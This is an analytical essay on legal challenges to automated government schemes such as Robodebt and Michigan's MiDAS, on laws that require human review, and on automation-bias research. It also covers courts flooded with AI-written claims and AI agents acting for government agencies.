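Automated schemes are often well suited to class actions. To certify a class that seeks an injunction, a judge must find that one order would help every member and that the members share a question whose answer would settle a central issue for all of them. Software that applies one rule to everyone tends to raise such a question. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits and Classwide Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a close precedent, *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), in which the Supreme Court upheld a nationwide class of people whose Social Security overpayments the government was recovering.

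But a claim about notice or a hearing is harder to bring for a group than a claim that the whole scheme is illegal. The legality of averaging was the same for all 433,000 people with averaged debts. In *Cahoo*, the proposed class failed partly because whether someone received adequate notice differs from person to person.

An association can sue over a policy that affects its members, and an agency can't easily end that case by correcting one person's record. The association of university leaders is using this approach against the mass visa revocations, and SyRI's challengers used a similar one.

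American states can sue as well, but only over injuries to themselves. In *Trump v. California* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court suspended an injunction that a group of states had won against an executive order on elections. The Court thought the states probably lacked standing because the order gave instructions only to federal agencies. Many automated schemes also start as internal instructions, so challengers may have to wait until a scheme harms someone.

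Ombudsmen and public inquiries can examine a scheme without a plaintiff, so an agency can't stop them by settling. But they rely on officials for information, and in the case of Robodebt, officials misled the Ombudsman. They also can usually only make recommendations. Inquiries can come late, too. The Royal Commission reported more than three and a half years after Robodebt had ended, so its main practical effect was a second compensation settlement, more than four times as large as the first.

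### Trump v. CASA and its substitutes

The broadest order an American judge could make against a government scheme was a universal injunction, which bars the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who have not sued. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that existing statutes probably do not give federal judges the power to issue one. The case concerned President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. An injunction may now be no broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief, although other people may benefit incidentally.

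The majority saw universal injunctions as a way to avoid the rules for class actions. Critics also objected that a single judge could halt a national policy on a limited record. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent that the burden of the ruling would fall disproportionately on "the poor, the uneducated, and the unpopular", because people who could not sue would remain subject to unlawful policies. The difference between the lag for the students and the lag for the Australian debtors gives her warning some support.

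*CASA* has so far had a smaller effect than either side might have expected. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) found that 14 of the 34 universal injunctions issued earlier in Trump's second term were still in force a year later, including Judge White's order for the foreign students. Courts had thrown out five, but only one of those decisions relied even partly on *CASA*. Judges also issued 16 new universal injunctions that year, mostly after finding that the plaintiffs needed relief that broad.

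New injunctions fell by 80%, from about 6.5 a month to 1.3. But the monthly rate of new executive orders also fell, by about 72%. Trump signed 164 before the ruling and 104 in the year after it. Much of the decline in injunctions may reflect fewer new policies to challenge.

Some plaintiffs have switched to class actions. Thirteen days after *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a class of all the infants affected by the citizenship order and blocked the order for them. The Supreme Court struck the order down on June 30, 2026. Justice Samuel Alito had cautioned that if judges certified such classes too freely, they would in effect bring back universal injunctions.

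Others ask for vacatur, in which a judge cancels an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act, normally for everyone. Hepsen recommends it to lawyers in *Immigration Ruling Maps Alternative To Universal Injunctions*, after a Rhode Island court vacated policies that had frozen immigration decisions for people from 39 countries. But the Act does not cover the president's own orders, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) thought vacatur's legal status might become more precarious. The legal scholar Sohoni (2026) considers the overall effect of *CASA* hard to estimate because there are so many routes to much the same result.

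If a judge protects only the plaintiffs, the government can obey each ruling without appealing and go on applying the policy to everyone else, much as Australia did with its tribunal losses. Not appealing also keeps the question away from the Supreme Court. The government did appeal its defeats over the citizenship order, but it had promised the justices that it would.

### Schemes that a legislature has authorised

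Most of the final rulings against these schemes were based on missing legal authority, as the table shows, while the Dutch rulings against risk models were based on discrimination and privacy. None rested on a right to a hearing. *Bauserman* settled before any judge reached the due process question.

American judges usually avoid a constitutional question if a statute or regulation can settle the case. Plaintiffs also have good reason to argue that a scheme lacks legal authority, because if that argument succeeds, the scheme is unlawful for everyone.

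In a recent class action, immigrants sought notice before the government deported them to countries not named in their removal orders. A judge required notice and a chance to object, but the Supreme Court suspended that injunction in 2025. Law360's *Justices Allow Third-Country Removals To Resume, For Now* reports that the justices have since let such deportations resume while they review the practice. These orders are temporary, so they do not settle whether the immigrants have a right to notice.

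A legislature can pass a law that gives a scheme the legal authority it lacks. If Australia's Parliament had made averaged income the legal basis for future benefits, the argument that ended Robodebt would not have worked for those payments. The worker in the earlier example, who declared everything correctly, would have legally owed A$5,850, even though the rule would have been just as unfair.

People challenging a scheme that the legislature has authorised need a higher law to appeal to. The Dutch parliament had authorised SyRI, but judges could still reject it under the European Convention on Human Rights. In the United States, a challenger would have to rely on equal protection or due process, and under *Mathews* the government could cite the cost of hearing so many people. Australia's constitution has no general due process clause, so its welfare recipients would have had little to argue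 in court if parliament had authorised the scheme used against them.

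## Laws and human review meant to preserve a hearing

When a legislature authorises an automated scheme, it can also require notice, reasons and review. Most attempts to do so rely on human review, in which an official checks an automated output before or after it takes effect. This check is only one part of a hearing, because the person affected may never get to speak to the official.

### Technological due process

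In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that software had let American agencies make rules and decide cases in a single step, without the safeguards for either. An agency normally has to publish a new rule for comment and offer a hearing when it applies a rule to one person. But programmers often altered benefit rules while turning them into code, and the public could not see the changes. An audit of the Texas benefits system found wrong decisions in four of six food stamp test cases. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its health coverage in six months.

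Staff in both states reviewed the computer's decisions and made them final, yet the errors got through. Citron blamed automation bias, and concluded that adding a reviewer makes less difference than people assume. She proposed several other safeguards:

- an audit trail that records the facts and the rule behind every step of a decision;
- notices that use the audit trail to give people the actual reasons;
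- training that teaches hearing officers that software makes mistakes, and a duty to explain in detail why they relied on it;
- tests on invented cases with known answers, before launch and after every change of policy.

In Robodebt, an audit trail would have shown that the system spread a person's yearly wages evenly across 26 fortnights, and a notice based on it would have told people what to dispute. Testing the system on the case of someone who worked half the year would have exposed the false debt. However, Human Services already knew that averaging inflated debts, so a test protects people only if someone is required to act on the result.

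Citron also wanted to repair the cost-benefit test in *Mathews* by having judges count everyone a software correction would help. In an example with invented numbers, a program refuses someone a benefit worth $2,000, there is a one in five chance that the program is at fault, and an expert would charge $40,000 to find out why it refused. The expected gain for that person is $400, so a judge who counted only that gain would refuse to order the study. If the same fault affects 5,000 people, the expected gain is $2 million.

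*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) questions whether agencies that automate should hold so much power at all. The usual justification for agencies is that legislators lack the expertise and flexibility to handle complicated matters themselves. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's care needs with an algorithm, which reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in litigation that they did not know how the system worked, and in many instances they could not have found its errors themselves. Calo and Citron argue that an agency in that position has given up the expertise that justified its authority.

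"The Automated Administrative State", by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, argues that agencies weaken the case for their own authority when they hand decisions to software they don't understand. It would have agencies choose tools that add to their abilities, and does not call for abolishing agencies or banning software. The argument is much stronger against Arkansas, where officials struggled to explain the software that cut disabled people's home care hours, than against an agency whose staff understand their software and can correct it.

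### What the rules would have required for an automated debt

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Robodebt probably would not have qualified for the last exception, because it had no proper legal basis.

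The word "solely" gives an agency a reason to add an official who approves whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A woman whose loan application had failed asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The bureau said that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The judges held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, they reasoned, the bureau could refuse to explain because it had not made the decision, and the lender would not know the method. In a February 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

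The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Agencies will have to assign oversight to people who have the training and authority to override the system and who are aware of automation bias. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. These duties were to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for benefits systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

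The delay may matter less than the Act's definition of AI, which excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Averaging and Michigan's logic trees were both such rules, so the Act would probably not have covered two of the most harmful schemes in this field, though it would cover a more sophisticated and perhaps more accurate system.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone unless those decisions use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond and contest it, but a human has to intervene only after the decision is made, and only if the person asks. A decision counts as automated unless a human was meaningfully involved, so organisations cannot avoid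 the rules by having someone give token approval.

*Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024), by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, suggests that when an agency can't explain how its system works, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and have an official make the decision again, which would put the burden back on the agency.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, covers simple rule-based software as well as AI. Departments rate their own systems from I to IV according to likely impact. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. At the lower levels, software can decide alone, though people still get an explanation and a way to challenge the result. A small debt that the department can later refund looks like a moderate, reversible harm, so an agency planning a system like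 Robodebt could have rated it level II in good faith.

White House memorandum M-24-10 required US federal agencies to provide notice, human consideration and remedies when AI contributed to adverse decisions (Abiri 2026, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*). M-25-21, which replaced it in April 2025, still requires human oversight and access to an appeal for "high-impact" AI, but drops the separate duty to notify people of adverse decisions. People who don't know that software contributed to a decision are less likely to appeal. M-25-21 also excludes systems that only follow human-written rules, and it does not bind state agencies such as Michigan's.

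| Rule | Would it cover Robodebt's averaging? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an official really made the decision | No automated debt without a law that authorises it and provides safeguards |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably not | Trained overseers with power to override, and an explanation |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes | Information, a chance to respond, and an official's review on request |
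| Canada's directive | Yes | An explanation and a way to challenge, plus a human decision at levels III and IV |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Probably not | Human oversight and a route to appeal |

None of these protections would have helped much if the official had to apply the same formula. A caseworker told to divide annual income by 26 would have calculated the same debt as the software.

### Australia's aged-care tool

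The Australian government accepted the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations for a law on automated decisions and a body to monitor them, but has implemented neither, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework, but its *AI Consumer safety priorities* gives no date. The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reports that a minister called the plan a "code of practice" for the public service. A code would be weaker than a statute unless people could enforce it in court.

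Statutes that allow automation usually treat the system's decision as that of a minister or senior official, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). This makes that person legally responsible, even if they never saw the case. An earlier version (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2025) calls it "good practice" to require that people be told when a system decided their case. From December 2026, privacy law will require organisations to describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies, but readers will not learn from a policy whether an agency used software in their own case.

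Meanwhile, the government removed officials' power to correct results set by algorithms in Support at Home, a programme that pays for care so that older people, many of them frail, can stay in their own homes. An assessor answers the questions in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and algorithms then set the person's funding level and priority. Assessors lost the power to override the result on November 1, 2025, under a decision made before the 2024–25 budget, a Senate inquiry heard (*What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic).

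The government more likely removed assessors' power to override classifications to control spending and consistency than because software was cheap. Software made that control easy to impose, but its low cost is a poor explanation for the change. The government still pays people to carry out the assessments, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, and removing the override saved little of their time. The health department has defended standardisation as a way to share limited funding consistently, and an assessor who can't raise a classification can't increase its cost.

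People objected in large numbers. Aged Care Guide reports 989 requests for review, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June the department had finalised 606, with these results:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not specified | 65 |

Reviewers changed 22% of all finalised cases and 59% of the 224 that they either affirmed or changed. The parties in *Mathews* disputed a similar gap. The 59% figure better measures how reviewers judged the cases they considered, but people with strong grounds are more likely to ask for a review and persist with it, so neither figure is the tool's overall error rate.

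The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on October 26 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes the main finding, that assessors could not legally replace a result, even one they thought clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" and found that the department had not complied with the Royal Commission's two recommendations. He did not test whether the results were clinically correct.

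The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 later assessments. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why Aged Care Guide reported, from a Senate hearing, that the algorithm was never trialled before its launch. The tool combines 11 separate instruments, and Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that their errors compound. If each instrument were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right in 57% of assessments. Some errors would not change the funding level, so this figure does not estimate the tool's accuracy, but it is a good reason to measure that accuracy.

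*Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman recommended a law letting officials substitute their own decision for the algorithm's, and that a Senate committee made a similar demand in November. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, objects that the government's fix covers only "clearly incorrect" results.

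On September 7, Chaney introduced a bill covering the whole federal government. It would require agencies to assess risks, notify people and explain decisions, and would generally forbid automating discretionary judgments, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). An official would have to be able to override the results of high-risk systems, and the Ombudsman would audit systems and oversee a public register. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that at least 23 agencies use automated decisions, but only four disclose this on their websites.

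The power to override would directly solve the aged-care assessors' problem. For a scheme like Robodebt, notice and explanation would probably matter more. The bill also prohibits unlawful automation, but Robodebt's income averaging was already unlawful, and officials hid that from the Ombudsman. A register would therefore help mainly by giving outsiders a way to find such schemes.

### How well people check a machine

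Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that most rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways they have not been shown to be capable of. Reviewers often miss a system's mistakes, and they override correct results as well as wrong ones. Green's more serious objection is that the promise of oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt and lets the agency blame the reviewer when the system fails. He would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works, and then seek public approval, before adopting a system.

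*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) supports the first part of his case. Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that alerted them to problems. When the computer missed a problem, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. The students with the computer had stopped looking at the gauges, even though these were accurate and in plain view.

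In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw the same advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert, and the study found no sign that they deferred more to the algorithm. The last experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which had probably made officials warier. The experiments also cannot rule out that people defer too much to both kinds of advice.

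In the 2025 study *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues gave 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests first and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

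In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested something close to Citron's training proposal. They studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half saw correct advice from a language model on six cases, and half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Average accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it did not stop the bad advice from lowering accuracy.

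American judges often ignored risk scores, but this took no extra effort. A caseworker who rejects a finished calculation, however, has to reconstruct it, explain why they disagree and perhaps fall behind on other cases.

The experiments also leave out the person affected. Their reviewers had to find a reason for doubt on their own, whereas a claimant at a hearing can bring payslips and point to the mistake. Australian tribunal members readily rejected income averaging once people appealed, which is the best reason to think that a right to be heard catches errors that internal oversight misses.

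### Conditions for a useful review

Reviewers need enough time to consider each case, but laws that require human involvement seldom specify how much. Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week. Spending 30 minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours a week, or 250 people working 40 hours each. At one minute per notice, eight or nine people could have done it. An agency could call either process human review, just as armies do when an officer spends seconds on a target.

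Time is of little use to a reviewer without evidence from outside the system. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary can check the arithmetic but not the facts. The useful evidence was the employer's pay records in Robodebt and the claimant's own explanation in Michigan.

The reviewer must also be free to reach a different answer. Australia's aged-care assessors meet the person and see the evidence but cannot change the result. Michigan's investigators had to follow the same logic trees as the software. Formal authority may not be enough if managers count overrides as mistakes or expect reviewers to finish a fixed number of files each day.

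Finally, the agency has to measure how often reviewers reverse the software, and whether they do so in the right cases. A 1% reversal rate could mean that the software is rarely wrong or that reviewers aren't paying attention. The agency can test this by slipping in files with decisions it knows are wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 200 such files, or 30%, and reverse 1% of real ones. If all those reversals are correct and real errors are equally hard to spot, about 3.3% of the software's decisions are wrong, and 2.3% get past review. Publishing these figures would let courts and legislators see whether reviewers are catching the software's errors.

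### The cost of slower decisions

Any safeguard that takes an official's time can make someone else wait. About 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists both long waits and flaws in the assessment tool among the causes of people's decline. An extra review for everyone could lengthen the waits and do more harm than the errors it prevents.

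Sales adds that automation can make decisions more consistent, and that a well-designed system can leave a better record than a busy official does. Chaney accepts that software can free staff for complex cases. These are good arguments against reviewing everything, but they don't justify removing the override in aged care. People there were waiting for the assessment itself, so letting an assessor correct the result at the end would have added little to the wait.

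Agencies can limit the delay by letting software approve claims but not refuse them. Canada's immigration department does roughly this with some visitor visas. Software can find routine applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. Most people then get a quick answer, and officials spend their time on those who stand to lose something. This works less well for debts and fraud, where the agency starts the case and every finding goes against the person. An agency that can't review each of these cases properly would have to pursue fewer people.

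## Automated claims from the public and how agencies respond

An agency can decide how many people to pursue, but not how many file claims. Anyone may apply for a benefit, and those the agency refuses may usually object, appeal and sue. Agencies could offer these rights partly because few people made full use of them. Claimants had to learn the rules, write a legal argument and meet the deadlines, and many gave up. In Surden's terms, that effort was a latent structural constraint, though here it protected the agency from the public. Chatbots remove much of this work, since they can explain a refusal letter and draft an appeal within minutes.

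Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use "agentic flooding" to describe what happens when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a government service. Strictly speaking, an AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and acts through other software, for example by filling in forms on a website, but Schmitz and colleagues also count ordinary chatbots. In 87% of their cases, the AI mainly wrote text, and people generally did the rest by hand.

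### How the study found its 84 cases

The search covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits and tax to public consultations. A language model with web access named 2,288 services that might be receiving more AI-written requests. Further model calls gathered evidence on the services and criticised it, and the first author made the final decision on each case. To stay in the dataset, a case needed:

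- a plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use;
- evidence of a matching change in the number or content of requests;
- a statement by the agency or another reputable source that AI was responsible.

That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Courts and legal services made up the largest group, with 19 cases. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42.

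The evidence that AI caused the surges is weak. Schmitz and colleagues plot yearly submissions from 2018 to 2025 for 12 services. Only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and some began earlier. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly counts, and because the search kept only positive cases, it can't show how common flooding is. Schmitz and colleagues claim no causal effect, but they argue that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. Those officials may not be so independent, because they read similar news and an overloaded agency may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own refusals or staffing.

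The study also includes a risk matrix, which rates services by how likely a flood is and how much damage it would do. A flood is more likely if capable AI is widely available, the service is easy for software to reach, applying used to take a lot of effort, and a successful claim pays well. It does more damage if the agency has little spare capacity, must by law process every request, or has a budget based on many eligible people not applying. By this reasoning, courts and tax offices are among the most exposed. The factors are sensible, but they come mostly from theory and earlier surges, and Schmitz and colleagues have not tested whether they predict anything.

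### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants seldom pay anything and don't need a lawyer. Those who can't wait a year or more for the full case can file an urgent application for a provisional order from a judge. A survey by a German judges' journal found that ordinary suits rose by 10% in 2025 and urgent applications by 47%, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026).

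Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of a court that serves 2.3 million people, allows a closer look.

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new cases | 11,007 | 9,570 | 10,850 |
| Urgent applications | 861 | 705 | 1,080 |
| New cases per full-time judge | 339 | 306 | 369 |

The court thinks AI explains much of the jump in urgent applications. The jump began in the second half of 2025, many applicants had no lawyer, and their briefs were often extremely long and cited laws or judgments that did not exist. But according to the report, a regional authority had also changed its practice on funding nursery assistants, and the resulting cases were mostly urgent. The court also had fewer judges. New cases rose by 13%, while new cases per judge rose by 21%, so roughly a third of the extra load on each judge came from having fewer judges.

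The surge also started from a low base. Duisburg had more new cases in every year from 2016 to 2021 than in 2025. Nationally, new social court cases fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to VdK (2026), a welfare association. In an answer published by the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament, Bavaria's government attributes the rise there to changes in the law and a weak economy. Nobody counts AI-written briefs, so the courts can't tell how much of the increase is due to chatbots.

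### American federal courts and Australian information requests

Better figures come from the United States, where *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which somebody appeared without a lawyer had long been about 11%, but reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. If the number of cases with lawyers had stayed constant, that rise would mean 63% more cases without them. By mid-2025, these cases were also creating more work, with 158% more motions, orders and other entries in their first 180 days than the average before AI.

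Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors are unreliable, especially on legal text. However, the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before AI chatbots, so false alarms probably don't explain the increase.

The response makes a stronger case for other causes. The rise began in 2021, when household debt was growing, and the largest yearly jump came in 2025, as federal agencies dropped enforcement cases they might once have brought on people's behalf. It also notes that the same share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, before chatbots could have been the cause. Shah and Levy found the recent growth in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases but not in patent or securities cases. That pattern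 is consistent with AI use, since AI is good at formulaic documents, but also with financial hardship, since people losing their homes are unlikely to be involved in patent cases. Shah and Levy do not claim that AI caused the growth.

The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for requesting agency records under freedom-of-information law, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. Schmitz and colleagues classify this case as a rise in the number of requests, not their complexity. This makes AI's share hard to establish, because a short request written by a chatbot may look like any other. Australia's workplace tribunal has published an estimate that its workload rose 70% over three years, partly because of AI, according to The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*.

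### Valid claims that effort had suppressed

Many of the people who now file would have had a good case before AI, too. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) summarises a report by welfare groups and lawyers on Germany's job centres, which pay basic welfare benefits. According to the report, about a third of suits against job centres completed in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, as did between a quarter and a third of objections. About half of the successful objections succeeded because of the job centre's own mistakes. Urgent cases against job centres then rose by 125% in the first seven months of 2026. A spokeswoman for one of the groups said the centres had become much harsher, which would produce more valid complaints with or without AI.

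Success rates in Saxony barely fell, which suggests that the new claims were not mostly worthless. Claimants won at least partly in 26.05% of urgent decisions in 2024 and 24.42% in 2025, according to the *Jahrespressebericht der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025*. As a rough illustration, if decisions had grown by 47%, as urgent applications did nationally, every 100 in 2024 would have become 147, and the successes would have risen from 26 to about 36. The 47 extra cases would have included about ten successes, a rate of 21%. That is somewhat lower than before, but each success is a person who was owed help and might not otherwise have asked for it.

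The American results are less encouraging. Levy told MLex that it is still "very, very, very rare" for someone without a lawyer to win. The Georgetown response notes that these litigants now lose slightly less often and settle slightly more often, though nobody knows whether AI is the reason.

Easier appeals might have shortened Robodebt. Human Services could ignore its tribunal defeats because there were so few. If chatbots had helped even 5% of the 433,000 people with averaged debts to appeal, the tribunal would have received more than 21,000 cases, involving about A$88 million at the average debt. The tribunal could not have heard them quickly, but the department would have found it much harder to treat each case as an exception.

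### Which responses shrink access to a hearing

| Response | What it reduces | Effect on the right to be heard |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Number of claims | Shuts out people who can't pay, even with strong cases |
| Identity checks | Repeated and fake claims | Shuts out people without accepted documents |
| Limits on length | Reading time | Small, if people can add evidence later |
| More staff | Waiting time | None |
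| Simpler rules | Number of disputes | Fewer people need a hearing, but unusual circumstances count for less |
| Automated handling | Staff time per claim | Depends on whether software sorts claims or decides them |

Fees are quick to introduce and have worked in earlier surges, but they filter claims badly. Suppose filing a claim takes effort worth €60. One person has a 50% chance of winning €100, and another has a 10% chance of winning €500. Each claim is worth €50 on average, so neither person files. If a chatbot cuts the effort to €5, both file. Adding a €55 fee brings the total back to €60 and deters both, including the person with the stronger case.

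A fee that the court refunds to winners would work better. The first person would expect to lose €27.50 in fees, for a total cost of €32.50, and would still file. The second would expect to lose €49.50, for a total of €54.50, and would not file. But this works only if both people can pay €55 upfront, and many people in a social court are there because they have no money.

Germany may charge applicants a fee for urgent court applications written with AI. The state justice ministers took up the proposal in November 2026, according to Schebitz (2026), in *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*. Courts would then have to identify which applications were written with AI. Detectors can wrongly flag the writing of non-native speakers, and the Duisburg court notes that some claimants use AI to overcome a language barrier. The $405 fee for filing a suit in American federal courts did not prevent the surge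 there, although judges can waive it for poor litigants.

Identity checks let an agency limit how many claims each person files and make it harder for an organised campaign to pose as thousands of people. They don't limit the length of submissions. A strict cap on claims would also hurt anyone who needs to contest several wrong decisions.

Length limits address the more common problem in the dataset. Some German submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages, and judges must examine what they receive, however it was written. At two minutes a page, a 300-page complaint takes ten hours to read. A ten-page limit would save most of that time without denying anyone a hearing, and claimants can use a chatbot to shorten their complaints. Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), a German judges' association, prefers to help people file online. That should produce shorter and more relevant claims, though it would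 take longer to set up.

More staff would preserve access completely. Duisburg would need about six full-time judges on top of its 29 to bring the load per judge back to its 2024 level. One court could afford that, but training and appointing judges takes years, while claims can surge within months.

Simpler rules would prevent some disputes. Many of Duisburg's welfare cases concern whether somebody's rent is "appropriate", a term that neither the statute nor local rules define. A published rent limit for each area would settle most of these cases, but it would disadvantage tenants who have a good reason to pay more.

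### How a flood leads to automated decisions

Governments responded to the surge with their own AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases and added fees or other obstacles in 14. Most of the tools handle a single step, such as sorting public comments or spotting forged medical certificates. The head of the judges' association in Saxony-Anhalt also wants judges to have AI, so that AI-written briefs of hundreds of pages can't paralyse the courts, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Sachsen-Anhalts Richterbund will KI-generierte Schriftsätze von Bürgern mit KI kontern* (2026).

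Even summarising a long brief carries a risk, because a judge who reads only the summary may never see the one fact that matters. Sorting cases carries a similar risk. The Law Gazette reported that in Britain, a working group of the Administrative Justice Council has endorsed software that checks eligibility, flags missing evidence and suggests a type of hearing. Telling people that a payslip is missing helps them, but sending a disputed case to a decision on paper may deprive them of their only chance to speak to the judge.

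A backlog creates pressure to automate further, whatever caused it. Britain's asylum appeal backlog nearly doubled in a year, and immigration judges have received training in a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot that drafts outlines and summaries, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. An agency could next let software reject the claims that look weakest, and it would have a stronger legal defense than usual. Under *Mathews*, the burden of hearing everyone counts against a hearing, and the public would have created that burden, not the agency. Wrong rejections would then bring more appeals, which are also easy to write, and add to the backlog that led the agency to automate.

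### Turning private requests into shared answers

mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* proposes a way to reduce demand without putting up barriers. mySociety is a British charity that runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes freedom-of-information requests along with the replies. Once one person has obtained a document, everyone else can read it without asking. Cheap requests are then less of a problem, because each answer removes the need for others like it.

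This works for information that many people want, but not for most benefit claims, since one person's disability payment doesn't pay anybody else. For those claims, mySociety recommends either funding more of them or rationing openly, by criteria that fit the purpose of the service. The British Academy, for example, chooses partly at random among grant applications above a quality threshold instead of demanding ever more detailed applications. In planning disputes, where one side can win only if the other loses, both sides can use AI to send more objections without either gaining an advantage. mySociety would replace that contest with early negotiation, a much larger reform than building a website.

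People who complain about a faulty rule each want their own money back, but they all make the same argument. If Australia's tribunal had published its rulings against income averaging, a chatbot could have found them for later welfare recipients. Appeals would probably have risen at first, and would have fallen again only once the department applied the rulings to people who had not appealed.

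## AI agents that act for government agencies

Agencies can use the same tools as the people who write to them. An AI agent could in principle handle a whole case, from opening the file and requesting missing documents to reaching a finding, writing the letter and stopping the payment. Advocates suggest starting with work such as eligibility checks, fraud detection and permits. The World Economic Forum (2026) quotes Manuel Kilian, who runs a government technology centre in Berlin, as saying that agents let governments move from automating single tasks to "delivering entire outcomes".

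### What an agent adds to a score or a data match

| Step | Risk score in court | Michigan's MiDAS | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Staff enter facts from the record | Compares databases and sends a fixed questionnaire | Searches files, reads letters and payslips, asks follow-up questions |
| Reaching a finding | The judge decides | Fixed rules | A language model assesses the material |
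| Giving reasons | The judge writes or states them | Standard notices | A letter about the person's own facts |
| Carrying out the decision | Court staff | Bills the person and claims their tax refunds | Whatever its permissions allow |

The MiDAS software sent notices and collected money without any AI. An AI agent can also read messy documents and write about them, which used to take a caseworker.

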